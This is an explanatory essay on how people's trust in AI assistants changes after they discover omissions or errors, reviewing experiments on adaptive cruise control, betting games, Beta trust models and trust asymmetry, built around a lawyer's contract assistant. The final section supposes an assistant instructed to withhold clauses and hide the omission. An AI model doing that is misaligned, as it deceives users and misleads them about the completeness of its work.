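How far trust should fall also depends on the omission rates themselves. If a patchy assistant left something out of only 5 outputs in 100, the same discovery would raise the expected rate from 1.2% to 1.8%, a change few users would notice. And where nearly every output lacks something, as may be true of the hospital summaries that Lin and colleagues studied, users learn little about how often omissions occur from finding one more. A user who then loses trust may be right to, but mainly because they trusted the summaries too much before.

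Even two users who expect the same omission rate can justifiably react differently. The benchmark that Biswas and colleagues use treats a person's initial belief as if it came from *S* earlier outputs. After one failure, someone who expected 2% failures should expect

(0.02*S* + 1) / (*S* + 1).

If the belief carries as much weight as ten outputs, the expected omission rate rises to 11%, almost the same as in the lawyer's case, but if it carries as much weight as a hundred, the rate rises only to 3%. A large fall in trust can therefore be rational, and an experiment that measures only the size of the fall cannot show that people overreacted. Researchers have also fitted a related model, based on the beta distribution, to people's trust ratings.

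All these calculations assume the omission is real. A warning from an automatic checker is much weaker evidence. One method that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes caught 20.9% of notes with an omission, but also flagged 10.0% of those without one. With the lawyer's two rates, such a checker would be only 1.2 times as likely to flag a patchy assistant's work, so a flag would raise the probability that the assistant is patchy from 5% to 6%. The lawyer should look up the clause before revising their opinion of the assistant.

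Prior trust can also affect whether a user accepts that anything is missing. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) discusses a model by Eric Olsson in which people revise their belief in a claim and their trust in its source together. People find a doubtful claim more believable when they trust its source, but hearing the claim also lowers that trust. A lawyer who strongly trusts the assistant might therefore decide that the absent clause wasn't really a termination clause. This can be reasonable when the category is vague, but it also makes misplaced early trust harder to correct.

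Bayes' rule can only move belief among the explanations a person has considered. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. It may cause concern if it comes from a family member, but it looks like a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, who would be very unlikely to ask. Similarly, if every clause missing from the lawyer's list favoured the client's opponent, neither "nearly complete" nor "patchy" would explain the pattern well, and the lawyer should consider whether someone had instructed the assistant to withhold those clauses.

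In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so no failures were hidden. Across successes and failures together, they changed their beliefs on average by only about half as much as the benchmark required. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) later reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the reported changes were exactly zero. Among the nonzero changes, the slope was 0.95, where 1 matches the benchmark. This doesn't establish that people update correctly once they update at all, since the analysis selects the cases where they reported a change. Some of the zeros may also reflect rounding, or small changes that participants didn't bother to enter on a scale from 0 to 100.

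## How far does trust fall in experiments?

*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) reports the experiment closest to the lawyer's situation. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car when it gets too close to the one in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

### Limits that the description left out

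The researchers selected 51 people from 396 applicants and split them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the cruise control, including its problems. Another read an idealised description that left the problems out, and the third read a description that added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks. The cruise control was identical throughout, so the groups faced the same failures and differed only in what they had read.

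Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that trust and acceptance (roughly, how much drivers welcomed the system) grew steadily among drivers with the correct description. Both also grew among drivers who had read about imaginary problems, though from a lower start. Both fell steadily among drivers with the idealised description and did not recover.

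Trust fell only in the group that met problems it had not read about. The problems alone can't explain the fall, because the correctly informed drivers met the same ones and came to trust the system more. An inaccurate description alone can't explain it either, because the drivers who read about imaginary problems also had an inaccurate description, and their trust didn't fall.

Trust also kept falling after those problems had stopped being new. The drivers' mental models (their picture of what the system can do and where it fails) moved towards those of the correctly informed group. By the later drives, the groups knew much the same things about the cruise control, yet their trust was moving in opposite directions. The dissertation links lower trust to the mental effort of revising a wrong picture. Another possible reason, similar to the estimate of unfound omissions, is that a driver who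 has met two unlisted limits has grounds to expect a third, while a driver who has met only listed ones has some evidence that the list is complete. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Some of the fall was probably justified, because the idealised description had led drivers to trust the system somewhat more at first than its abilities warranted. But this excess was small and temporary. If the correctly informed drivers' trust was at about the right level, the decline was more than a correction, because it continued while their trust was rising.

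The researchers also measured behaviour by counting how often participants completed a visual task throughout each drive. A driver who expects trouble should stop doing the task and watch the road. The correctly informed drivers did this when a situation arose that the cruise control might not handle. The drivers given the idealised description did it only after experiencing the problem once, and from then on they also trusted the system less. But caution didn't depend on low trust, since the correctly informed drivers were cautious while their trust grew.

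Drivers who never encountered the imaginary problems tended to drop them from their mental models, and by the second drive they were already less alert in the relevant situations. Warnings may have other weaknesses. In a later simulator study, DeGuzman (2023) found that training drivers on a system's limits did not improve their reliance on it.

Drivers' reactions to a failure may depend more on their understanding of the system than on their trust in it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues compared drivers who already used adaptive cruise control with drivers who didn't. The users' mental model of the system influenced their reaction when the cruise control failed, but the researchers found no effect of trust. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

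### What 17 people per group can show

Small samples limit the cruise-control experiment in a similar way. A comparison between two groups of 17 has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for a psychological effect. The estimated difference between such groups has a margin of error of about 0.7 standard deviations. Measuring each driver three times helps because researchers can compare drivers with themselves, but only 17 people discovered an omission.

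The result is therefore decent evidence that trust fell after the omission and rose without it, but it doesn't reliably show how far trust fell, partly because small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. "Without recovery" refers to three drives in six weeks, so the experiment doesn't show whether trust would have returned after a year of ordinary use.

A follow-up on real roads supports part of the finding. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control and had read the relevant parts of the owner's manual. The drivers took the same route ten times in two months. Their trust followed a typical learning curve, rising most at the beginning, then levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km, and did not fall afterwards. This shows that trust can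 grow and stay fairly high when people know a system's limits, but because every driver had read the manual, it doesn't show what would have happened without it.

In the lawyer's case, the idealised description would be a product page that says the assistant finds every termination clause and doesn't mention that it struggles with long contracts. But the drivers were missing information about the system itself, not part of its output as the lawyer was. They also found out as soon as the cruise control failed to cope, whereas the lawyer had a month to act on the list before finding out.

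### Confident errors in a betting game

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) followed trust over a longer series of answers. The experiment predates most current language-model products, and its simulated question-answering system gave wrong answers rather than incomplete ones.

In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises because, in an earlier version with real trivia, people had looked up the answers to earn more.

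In its normal mode, the system was right 70% of the time. It stated a confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so any answer with a confidence above 55% was correct. A participant who worked out this pattern could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. The control group, which saw only the normal mode, judged 89% correctly and learned to bet more as the session went on.

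Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with a confidence of 70% to 100%, and then 45 more normal answers. Its bets averaged 5 cents, against the control group's 7 cents, and it judged 78% of the answers correctly. When participants were compared with their own earlier bets, the drop was 1.4 cents, a fifth of the control group's average bet.

A third group saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell much less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but their earnings afterwards were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0. The control group earned 5.2. The size of a fall in trust is therefore a poor guide to how much the failure costs the user.

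The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Change in bets (cents) | Average bet soon afterwards, up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The drop after a single confident error could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). A first discovered omission could still reduce trust. The simulated system normally got three answers in ten wrong, so participants had already seen it fail and learned little from one more failure. The lawyer, by contrast, had seen 20 lists with no visible fault before finding the two missing clauses.

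After five errors, the loss of trust lasted for the rest of the session. By question 40, participants had seen 25 normal answers in a row, but they still bet 5.3 cents while the control group bet 6.8. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had nearly recovered by then, with 90% correct against the control group's 92%.

Some of that reluctance is reasonable. Over the whole session, the system would have given about 14 right answers and five wrong ones with a confidence above 70%. A participant who went by that record would expect a highly confident answer to be right about three times in four, whereas in the control group it always was. Nobody had told participants that the fault was over, so they had to assume it was before they returned to full bets.

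The bets also measure participants' confidence in their own judgement, which is slightly different from trust in the system. Participants could bet heavily that an answer was wrong, so a low bet means they were unsure whether it was right. This may explain why nine errors lowered bets less than five did. Some participants may have learned to bet heavily against confident answers, and then lost money when those answers became reliable again. Participants earned 2.9 cents per question after nine errors and 5.3 cents after none, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

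### Does the loss stay with one kind of task?

In another version, the questions were either trivia or mathematics, and the system made confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants noticed where the errors were, but their bets still fell more than half as much on questions where the system had done nothing unusual.

Whether that was too much depends, as with the lawyer's short letters, on how plausible a general fault seemed beforehand. Participants in the betting game knew nothing about how the system worked, so a general fault may well have seemed plausible to them. The experiment also labelled every question with its type. An assistant's weak spot may be harder to recognise, for instance if it omits clauses from payment schedules in long contracts, and users who can't tell which tasks are affected are less able to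 limit their doubt to those tasks.

Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the effect of five errors as long-term. The average session lasted 6.7 minutes, so the 45 questions after the errors took about five. The researchers themselves suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken both trust and mistrust. Their data are better evidence that trust doesn't rebound within dozens of normal answers than that it stays low for weeks. (Whether single failures and successes change trust by different amounts is a separate question, which experiments with a rating after every trial can answer better.)

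### What people say about their own trust

The largest fall in trust in these experiments involved bets of a few cents. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 187 users about the tools they use in daily life. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as plausibly as a true one. The paper appeared in December 2025, but the users answered between December 2024 and January 2025, so they had used earlier models than today's.

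Of these users, 49% said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation rather than losing it entirely. Many answers fit this conclusion. One participant would trust the output fully if mistakes didn't matter, but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct.

The survey can't show whether these adjustments were the right size, because it didn't measure how reliable the answers were. "Unchanged" is also ambiguous, since it could describe both the few participants who said they had trusted the tools almost completely and those who had been sceptical from the start. Another 18% said they had never experienced a hallucination, and 14% weren't sure. If many of these people are among the 49% who reported unchanged trust, the share would be lower among participants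 who had noticed a hallucination.

Some people lost trust while taking the survey. The questionnaire contained an example of a hallucination, and at least two participants who apparently hadn't known about hallucinations reacted to it. One, the respondent mentioned earlier, came to doubt all past answers. The other wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust," and explained that they had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts.

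Like the lawyer reworking the old tally, both had realised that they could have been missing a kind of fault all along, though neither had found one in their own work. The remark about summaries may also be the closest the survey comes to a case of omission.

Self-reports are especially weak evidence here because people's accounts of their own behaviour were sometimes inconsistent. 38% said they always verify what the model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. But some of those who claimed to verify everything also mentioned using the model's summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues point out this contradiction and suggest comparing such answers with chat logs in future.

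Two participants said they now relied on the tools less for support, others said they had gone back to ordinary web searches, and some kept using the tools as before but with more suspicion. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 26% of the sample were students. The percentages describe that group at one point in time, and people who had given up on language models after a bad experience had less reason to respond.

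### No direct test with language models

No study published up to early October 2026 appears to have given people an incomplete answer from a language model, let them rely on it, shown them what it had left out, and then measured their trust. Several recent studies come close in different ways.

Park and colleagues left steps out of a model's reasoning but never revealed the omissions. They suggest that future work compare missing steps with information left out because everyone knows it, since the two may affect trust differently.

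Other studies test gaps that the user can see from the start. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants received genuine answers, hallucinations and open refusals. They thought the system was most confident in its genuine answers, less so in its hallucinations and least in its refusals, and explaining the refusals didn't reliably change that. They judged its definite answers to be no more confident than those of a system that never refused, so they didn't seem to take its refusals as a sign that it answered only when it was sure.

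*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared full compliance with different ways of refusing a request. People's opinions of a response depended most on whether it matched their expectations, and less on how fully the model complied. People reported both their expectations and their opinions in the same questionnaire, so the link may exist partly because satisfied people answer every question more favourably.

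Tolerance for gaps also varies with the task. In *CRiDiT*, a 2026 test of a method for tracking trust while people use an AI system, participants accepted incomplete output on open-ended tasks but were stricter about calculations, classification and sources. When an answer fell short, they asked again, and they saw having to keep asking as a bad sign in itself. This evidence comes from remarks in questionnaires and during the sessions, which the researchers treat as background to their measurements. If the pattern holds generally, the same omission should reduce trust more when the user asked for "every termination clause" than when they asked for "the main points".

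Two further studies gave people a chance to notice that an AI answer was lacking. *First Impressions* (2026) showed shoppers an AI summary together with user reviews. When the two conflicted, participants more often felt they needed more information, and they said they trusted the reviews more. Such a conflict might lead someone to discover that a summary had left out complaints, but the study didn't establish whether anything was missing.

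In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked participants to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. They then showed participants the same pair with an added explanation and asked them to choose again. Participants didn't always choose the better answer, and some ignored the explanation because they felt they knew the subject. The design would suit a test of omissions well, since the second screen would only need to show what each answer had left out.

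The most dramatic reaction comes from a pilot with very few participants. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people did office security tasks with a chatbot that sometimes gave bad advice. One participant described their trust as "shattered" and did not trust the chatbot at all from then on. Another, a non-expert, followed inaccurate advice and was glad to get a straight answer. The chatbot's advice was wrong rather than incomplete, and both participants' reactions depended first on whether they noticed the errors.

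The missing experiment would not be hard to run. One group could discover a gap in a summary after relying on it, a second could receive the same summary with the gap marked, and a third could discover an equally harmful error. The experiment would need about 175 people per group, fewer in total than Park and colleagues recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups.

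### Omissions and errors compared

Among the studies that follow trust after a failure, only the cruise-control experiment involves an omission, in this case a missing warning about the system. The betting game, the chatbot pilot and the hallucination survey involve errors, apart from the survey participant who worried about summaries.

In both experiments, trust held up after failures that people had reason to expect and fell after failures that came without warning. The control group in the betting game saw wrong answers 30% of the time, yet it raised its bets, because those answers came with low confidence. The correctly informed drivers also met failures, and they came to trust the cruise control more. An omission by definition comes without warning, so it belongs with the confident errors and the unlisted limits. This is an inference from two quite different experiments, but it is a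 better guide than the number of failures alone.

Trust also fell only partially across the experiments. Participants in the betting game who saw five confident errors still bet three quarters as much as the control group, and half of the people in the survey reported no change. Complete loss of trust appears mainly in individuals' own accounts.

There is less agreement on how long the loss lasts, partly because one experiment's time scale is five minutes and the other's is six weeks. The stakes were also low, since people in the betting game could lose at most 10 cents on an answer and the drivers were in a simulator. A late discovery with serious consequences, like the lawyer's, would probably bring a stronger reaction than the 1.4-cent drop in the betting game suggests, but no experiment has measured how much stronger.

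## Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

When people rate their trust in an automated aid after every use, a single failure usually lowers the rating by more than a single success raises it. Some asymmetry is expected even if people weigh failures and successes equally, because somebody who already trusts a system has more trust to lose than to gain. The common explanation is that people give failures more weight, but the asymmetry is an overreaction only if it is larger than their existing trust would produce.

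### Gains and losses, trial by trial

In an early study from 1992, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant for ten training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rate their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A pump responded wrongly on trials 26 and 40. According to Yang and colleagues, trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray modelled each rating as a function of the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In such a model, a fault also lowers later ratings, because each rating depends partly on the one before.

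In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants used an automated aid to diagnose and repair faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The aid worked about 20 times and failed once or twice, and participants rated their trust in it five times. Trust declined sharply after the failures, and the researchers concluded that failures affected trust more strongly than reliable performance did.

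Failures were rare in both experiments, so each one was also a surprise. Yang and colleagues tested whether trust is still lost faster than it is gained when failures are common. Their least reliable aid gave the wrong recommendation in 12 of 40 trials. They had told participants that the aid was imperfect, but not how imperfect. The average changes in trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

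| Participant's own choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The cleanest comparisons are between rows that differ only in whether the aid's recommendation was right. When participants were wrong both before and after the recommendation, a wrong recommendation lowered trust 2.6 times as much as a right one raised it. When they were right both times, the ratio was 3.1. But participants differed a great deal. The standard deviation of the losses was about as large as the average loss, so some participants must have reacted very little.

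Trust still ended up fairly high. After the last trial, the average rating was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. A reliable system succeeds far more often than it fails, so many small gains can balance a few large losses. The 80% aid has four successes for every failure, so trust in it holds steady only if each failure lowers trust four times as much as each success raises it. That ratio is 2.3 for the 70% aid and 9 for the 90% aid. The measured ratio of about three, which combines all three aids, lies within that range and doesn't by itself show that participants overreacted.

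### When the same failure costs more

Outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out, could make the loss of trust depend on something other than the aid's performance. In Yang and colleagues' study, participants sometimes picked the right picture before the aid recommended the wrong one. Their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 if they kept their choice and got it right (*p* = 0.01). The aid made the same mistake in both cases, so Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive a failure that does no harm.

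Another possible explanation is that participants chose whether to switch, and those who did may have trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a bad result from the effect of having followed bad advice. When the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points after a good result and 1.6 after a bad one, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.29).

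In a contrast effect, people judge something by comparing it with what they have just seen, here their own attempt. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had been wrong alone and by 1.2 when they had been right alone, a clear difference. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when the participant had been right alone and by 4.2 when they had been wrong too, but the evidence for this difference is only marginal (*p* = 0.07). Some of this may be sensible, because a picture that the participant recognised unaided was probably easier, and failing on an easy case is stronger evidence against an aid than failing on a hard one.

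No study has directly tested either effect with omissions, but both suggest predictions. If outcome bias carries over, the lawyer will lose more trust in the assistant when the two missing termination clauses are discovered after the client has acted on the list than when the lawyer spots them before sending it, even though the assistant missed the same clauses in both cases. Omissions that cause trouble are also more likely to be discovered, because trouble prompts people to recheck the source. Most of the omissions users know about may therefore be the kind that reduces trust the most.

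The contrast effect predicts a larger loss of trust when the lawyer would have found the clauses unaided. But someone who delegates the reading usually has no list of their own, so they have to guess what they would have found. Hindsight can distort that guess, because people who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A clause buried in a payment schedule may look obvious once a colleague has pointed it out.

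### How much asymmetry is reasonable

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple model that helps separate bias from arithmetic. It describes a user's trust with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *α* and *β*. The predicted level of trust is the distribution's mean,

*α* / (*α* + *β*).

The starting values of *α* and *β* represent the user's initial belief. Each success adds a weight w_s to *α*, and each failure adds w_f to *β*. If both weights are 1, as in the benchmark that Biswas and colleagues use, *α* and *β* count successes and failures up from those starting values.

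A user with *α* = 18 and *β* = 2 has a trust of 0.90. With both weights at 1, a failure lowers trust to 18/21, a loss of 0.043, and a success raises it to 19/21, a gain of 0.005. The failure has nine times the effect of the success, although the user weighs them equally. After one failure, it takes nine successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.90.

If a second user gives a failure a weight of 4, trust falls to 18/24, or 0.75. The loss is 0.15, and recovery takes 36 successes. Both users lose trust much faster than they regain it, but only the second gives failures extra weight.

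Equal weights and a heavier weight on failures would be easier to tell apart at lower levels of trust. For a user with equal weights who starts from *α* = 10 and *β* = 10, a success raises trust by 0.024 and a failure lowers it by the same amount. If that user starts from *α* = 2 and *β* = 18, a success has nine times the effect of a failure, because the user expects failures and learns little from another one. With a failure weight of 4 and the same total *α* + *β* = 20, a failure has the larger effect whenever trust is above about 0.22. An experiment that starts with high trust and adds one or two failures, as the two older ones did, is therefore a poor test for bias.

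The weights also determine where trust ends up. With a system that succeeds a share *r* of the time, the model's predicted trust eventually settles at

*r* w_s / (*r* w_s + (1 − *r*) w_f).

If a system is right 90% of the time, a user who weights successes and failures equally ends up with a trust level of 0.90. A user who weights each failure four times as heavily as a success ends up at 0.69 and keeps undertrusting the system however long they use it.

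Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who steered four simulated drones and received the drones' alerts about possible threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and the failure weight w_f was generally larger than the success weight w_s. This suggests that people give failures some extra weight. But four of the 39 almost always reported very low trust in drones that were at least 70% reliable. The model can reproduce such ratings only with a very heavy failure weight or a very pessimistic start, so these four may have exaggerated the difference between the weights. Guo and Yang call people like them "disbelievers," and they also identified "oscillators," whose trust swung up and down in ways the model didn't predict well.

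The final ratings in the picture experiment give another rough estimate. If 82 on the trust scale means expecting the aid to be right 82% of the time, and if trust had settled by trial 40, the long-run formula implies that a failure weighed 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. Neither assumption is certain, but this is a much smaller bias than the raw ratio of about three suggests.

Giving a failure some extra weight is justified when the failure is an omission. Guo and Yang assume in their model that the user learns at once whether the system succeeded, and they list delayed results as a problem for future work. In their own example of a failure, however, a household robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment without registering that the doctor has moved it, and the person finds out only at the doctor's office. Similarly, the lawyer would have counted the list of seven clauses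 as a success for a month. To correct the count, the lawyer has to move one from *α* to *β*, which lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.85, rather than to the 0.857 that would result from only adding one to *β*.

That correction is tiny, but the other lists raise a larger problem. As in the earlier calculation with two kinds of assistant, a list with no visible gap is weaker evidence than a confirmed success. If the lawyer finds one omission in four, and omissions are rare, such a list should add only about 0.25 to *α*. The lawyer then needs 36 clean lists to get back to 0.90 after one discovery, the same number as the user who gave failures a weight of 4. (The earlier calculation gave 62 because it used different starting beliefs.) A researcher who fitted the Beta model to this lawyer's ratings would find that failures weighed four times as much as successes, even though the lawyer had made no mistake.

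### Reputation and prior attitudes

The term "trust asymmetry" comes from research on how news about an organisation changes the public's trust in it. In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported a study in which people read 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, cite a later analysis of the same data. On a scale from −7 to +7, people said on average that bad news would lower their trust by 4.73 and good news would raise it by 3.07.

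These are people's predictions of how they would react, and the good and bad statements weren't equally strong evidence. The bad news included managers covering up a problem and employees being drunk on the job, while the good news included a year without problems and donations to local charities. One cover-up reveals more about a plant's management than one quiet year does. Slovic suggested that bad events tend to be specific and well defined, while good ones, such as a day of safe operation, are often too vague to count.

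Eiser and White tested this idea by separating single events from general policies. In their second study, which used a scale from −3 to +3, a bad event changed trust by 1.55 points and a good event by only 0.83. For policies, the two effects were nearly equal, at 1.68 points for bad ones and 1.69 for good ones. A good policy covers many future cases, so it provides more information than one good event. By analogy, a single complete list would raise the lawyer's trust in the assistant only a little, while a reliable change in how the assistant handles long contracts could raise it much more.

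What people already think of an organisation matters too. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but most respondents leaned against such food, so the bad news also confirmed what many of them believed. People with clear views for or against it mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Among people with intermediate attitudes, bad news still had the larger effect, which is some evidence of a bias towards bad news that prior opinion doesn't explain.

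In two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, people who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002, *New Information and Social Trust*). People with little trust in the nuclear industry also judged bad news about it to be more informative than good news.

The asymmetry even reversed in an experiment by Eiser and White. They described six good and six bad events and set them in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect for the nuclear industry, but good news had more effect for the pharmaceutical industry. They report a similar pattern for food additives. Warnings about colourants outweighed reassurance only among people who already disliked them, and good news tended to have the larger effect for vitamins.

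These results are hard to reconcile with the Beta model. If good and bad news have equal weight, people with little trust should react more to good news, because they expect bad news. But the people who distrusted the nuclear industry reacted more to bad news. One likely reason is that people have to interpret news, and they can dismiss a report as exaggerated or treat the event as an exception. Participants in the picture experiment could not do this, because the screen showed whether their final answer was correct.

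Omissions could resemble either situation. The lawyer's two missing clauses are hard to explain away, so the automation experiments are probably the better guide to that case. People disagree about what belongs in a summary, so prior opinion would have much more influence there on whether trust falls.

### Misses, false alarms and openness

Not every mistake lowers trust. Eiser and White asked people how eight events at a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. The managers either detected a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that there was no danger. In each case they were either open or less than fully open about what had happened.

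Correct decisions did not increase trust significantly more than mistakes did. This was mainly because trust rose when managers told the public about a false alarm, and it rose more than when they were open about a real danger they had detected. Trust fell heavily in only one of the eight cases, a miss that the managers covered up. It fell much less when they admitted ignoring corrosion in a storage tank, even though the corrosion had led to a toxic release.

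These findings, which Eiser and White call preliminary, concern single events that participants read about. A plant's neighbours may welcome a false alarm as a sign of caution, but someone who has to respond to alarms all day is burdened by each one. Eiser and White expect that several false alarms in a row would lower trust.

An omission is a miss, the kind of mistake that people tolerated less. It resembles the cover-up only if somebody knew about the gap and chose not to mention it. One assistant's omission might also make users doubt other assistants. In a later study by Eiser and White, participants lost trust in a doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe and, to a lesser extent, in doctors in general. That study concerned people in familiar professions, though, so its findings may not apply to AI assistants.

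### Early and late errors

The same mistake may cost more trust at the end of a session than at the beginning. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested this with 364 participants who played either a military operator or a social media moderator. Each participant saw 14 images with labels from a classifier, said whether they agreed with each label and learned the correct answer. The classifier made one mistake or none. The mistake was severe or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point in between. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image. The averages on a scale from 1 to 5 were:

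| Type of mistake | First image | Last image | Random point | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A minor mistake made almost no difference wherever it came. The asymmetry therefore weakens for small failures, at least when an aid gets everything else right. (The two groups in the last column saw no mistakes at all, so the gap of 0.14 between them gives an idea of how much these averages can vary by chance.)

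Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, a tendency to give recent events more weight, but their evidence that timing matters is weaker than this explanation implies. Trust differed by only 0.26 points between a severe first mistake and a severe last one, and they don't list that difference among the statistically significant ones. With roughly 45 people per group, it would be borderline even if it were the only comparison in the study. The significant differences were all between severe last mistakes in the military role and either minor mistakes or none. Freel and colleagues also cite robot experiments with conflicting results. Late failures did more damage in one, while severe early failures did more in another.

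Even if the difference is real, the early mistake may have reduced trust less, or it may have reduced trust just as much but left time for it to recover. Participants who saw the mistake first saw 13 correct labels after it before rating their trust, while those who saw it last saw none. Some comments suggest recovery, such as one participant's remark that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." The later correct labels did not reassure another participant, who thought humans should always check the results. Asking participants to rate their trust after every image would have distinguished between the two explanations.

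In the Beta model, the final level of trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, not on their order. Giving recent failures more weight therefore departs from that benchmark, but it can be reasonable if the system might have changed. A mistake on the last image could mean that the classifier has begun to fail, whereas 13 correct labels after an early mistake make that less likely.

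All the mistakes in this study were false alarms, and participants learned of each one immediately. By contrast, a user may discover an omission long after it happens. Suppose the first of the lawyer's 20 lists was incomplete, but the lawyer discovers the gap only after the twentieth. The lawyer has then seen no good lists since the discovery to soften its effect. The limited timing results suggest that the lawyer's reaction would depend on when they discovered the omission. What the omission implies about the assistant's next list depends more on when it happened. If the provider has replaced the underlying model since then, the omission is weaker evidence about the current model, even if the lawyer found it this morning.

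## Does it matter whether the system could not or would not give the rest?

So far the lawyer has mostly assumed that the assistant missed the two termination clauses. Suppose the provider now reports that the assistant lost track of a long payment schedule, or admits to instructing it to leave out certain clauses without mentioning the omission. The client is equally badly off either way, but the two explanations have very different implications for the assistant's other work.

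### What each cause implies

Researchers often divide trustworthiness into three parts. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes ability as having the skills a task needs, benevolence as having priorities in line with the other person's, and integrity as keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Missing a clause is a failure of ability. Withholding one puts someone else's interests ahead of the lawyer's, which counts against benevolence, and hiding that it was withheld counts against integrity.

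An assistant that leaves something out because it can't produce it usually does so on harder tasks. If it struggles with long contracts, the lawyer can limit the extra caution to those. But if the assistant is withholding material under a rule, that rule may apply to a one-page letter as much as to a long contract, so knowing which tasks are hard won't help the lawyer work out where it applies.

The rule may still be narrow. An assistant instructed to leave out recipes for explosives could still give complete answers about contracts. But the concealment should make the lawyer worry about every output. The lawyer had taken the lack of a notice to mean that nothing was missing, and now knows that the provider was willing to let the lawyer be misled in this way. There could be other hidden rules, and the lack of a notice is no evidence against them.

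Withheld material may also be harder to discover, particularly if the instruction to withhold it also covers anything that would reveal the omission. By the earlier estimate, a user who finds only one in twenty omissions should suspect 19 more for each one found.

A deliberate deception is also stronger evidence of dishonesty than a mistake is of incompetence. Competent people make mistakes, but honest people rarely hide things on purpose. Dishonest people are often honest when they have nothing to lose by it. A run of good lists can therefore do a lot to restore the assistant's reputation for skill, but much less to restore the provider's reputation for honesty.

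### Experiments with equal damage and different causes

Most experiments on this distinction use robots. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed an online game in which both kinds of violation do the same damage to the team's score. A player and a robot search separately for hidden objects over ten rounds. Gold stars add 100 points to the team's score and red circles subtract 100. Pink triangles also subtract 100, but they add 100 to the individual score of whoever collects them. A robot that collects red circles is performing badly, while one that collects pink triangles is gaining points for itself at the team's expense.

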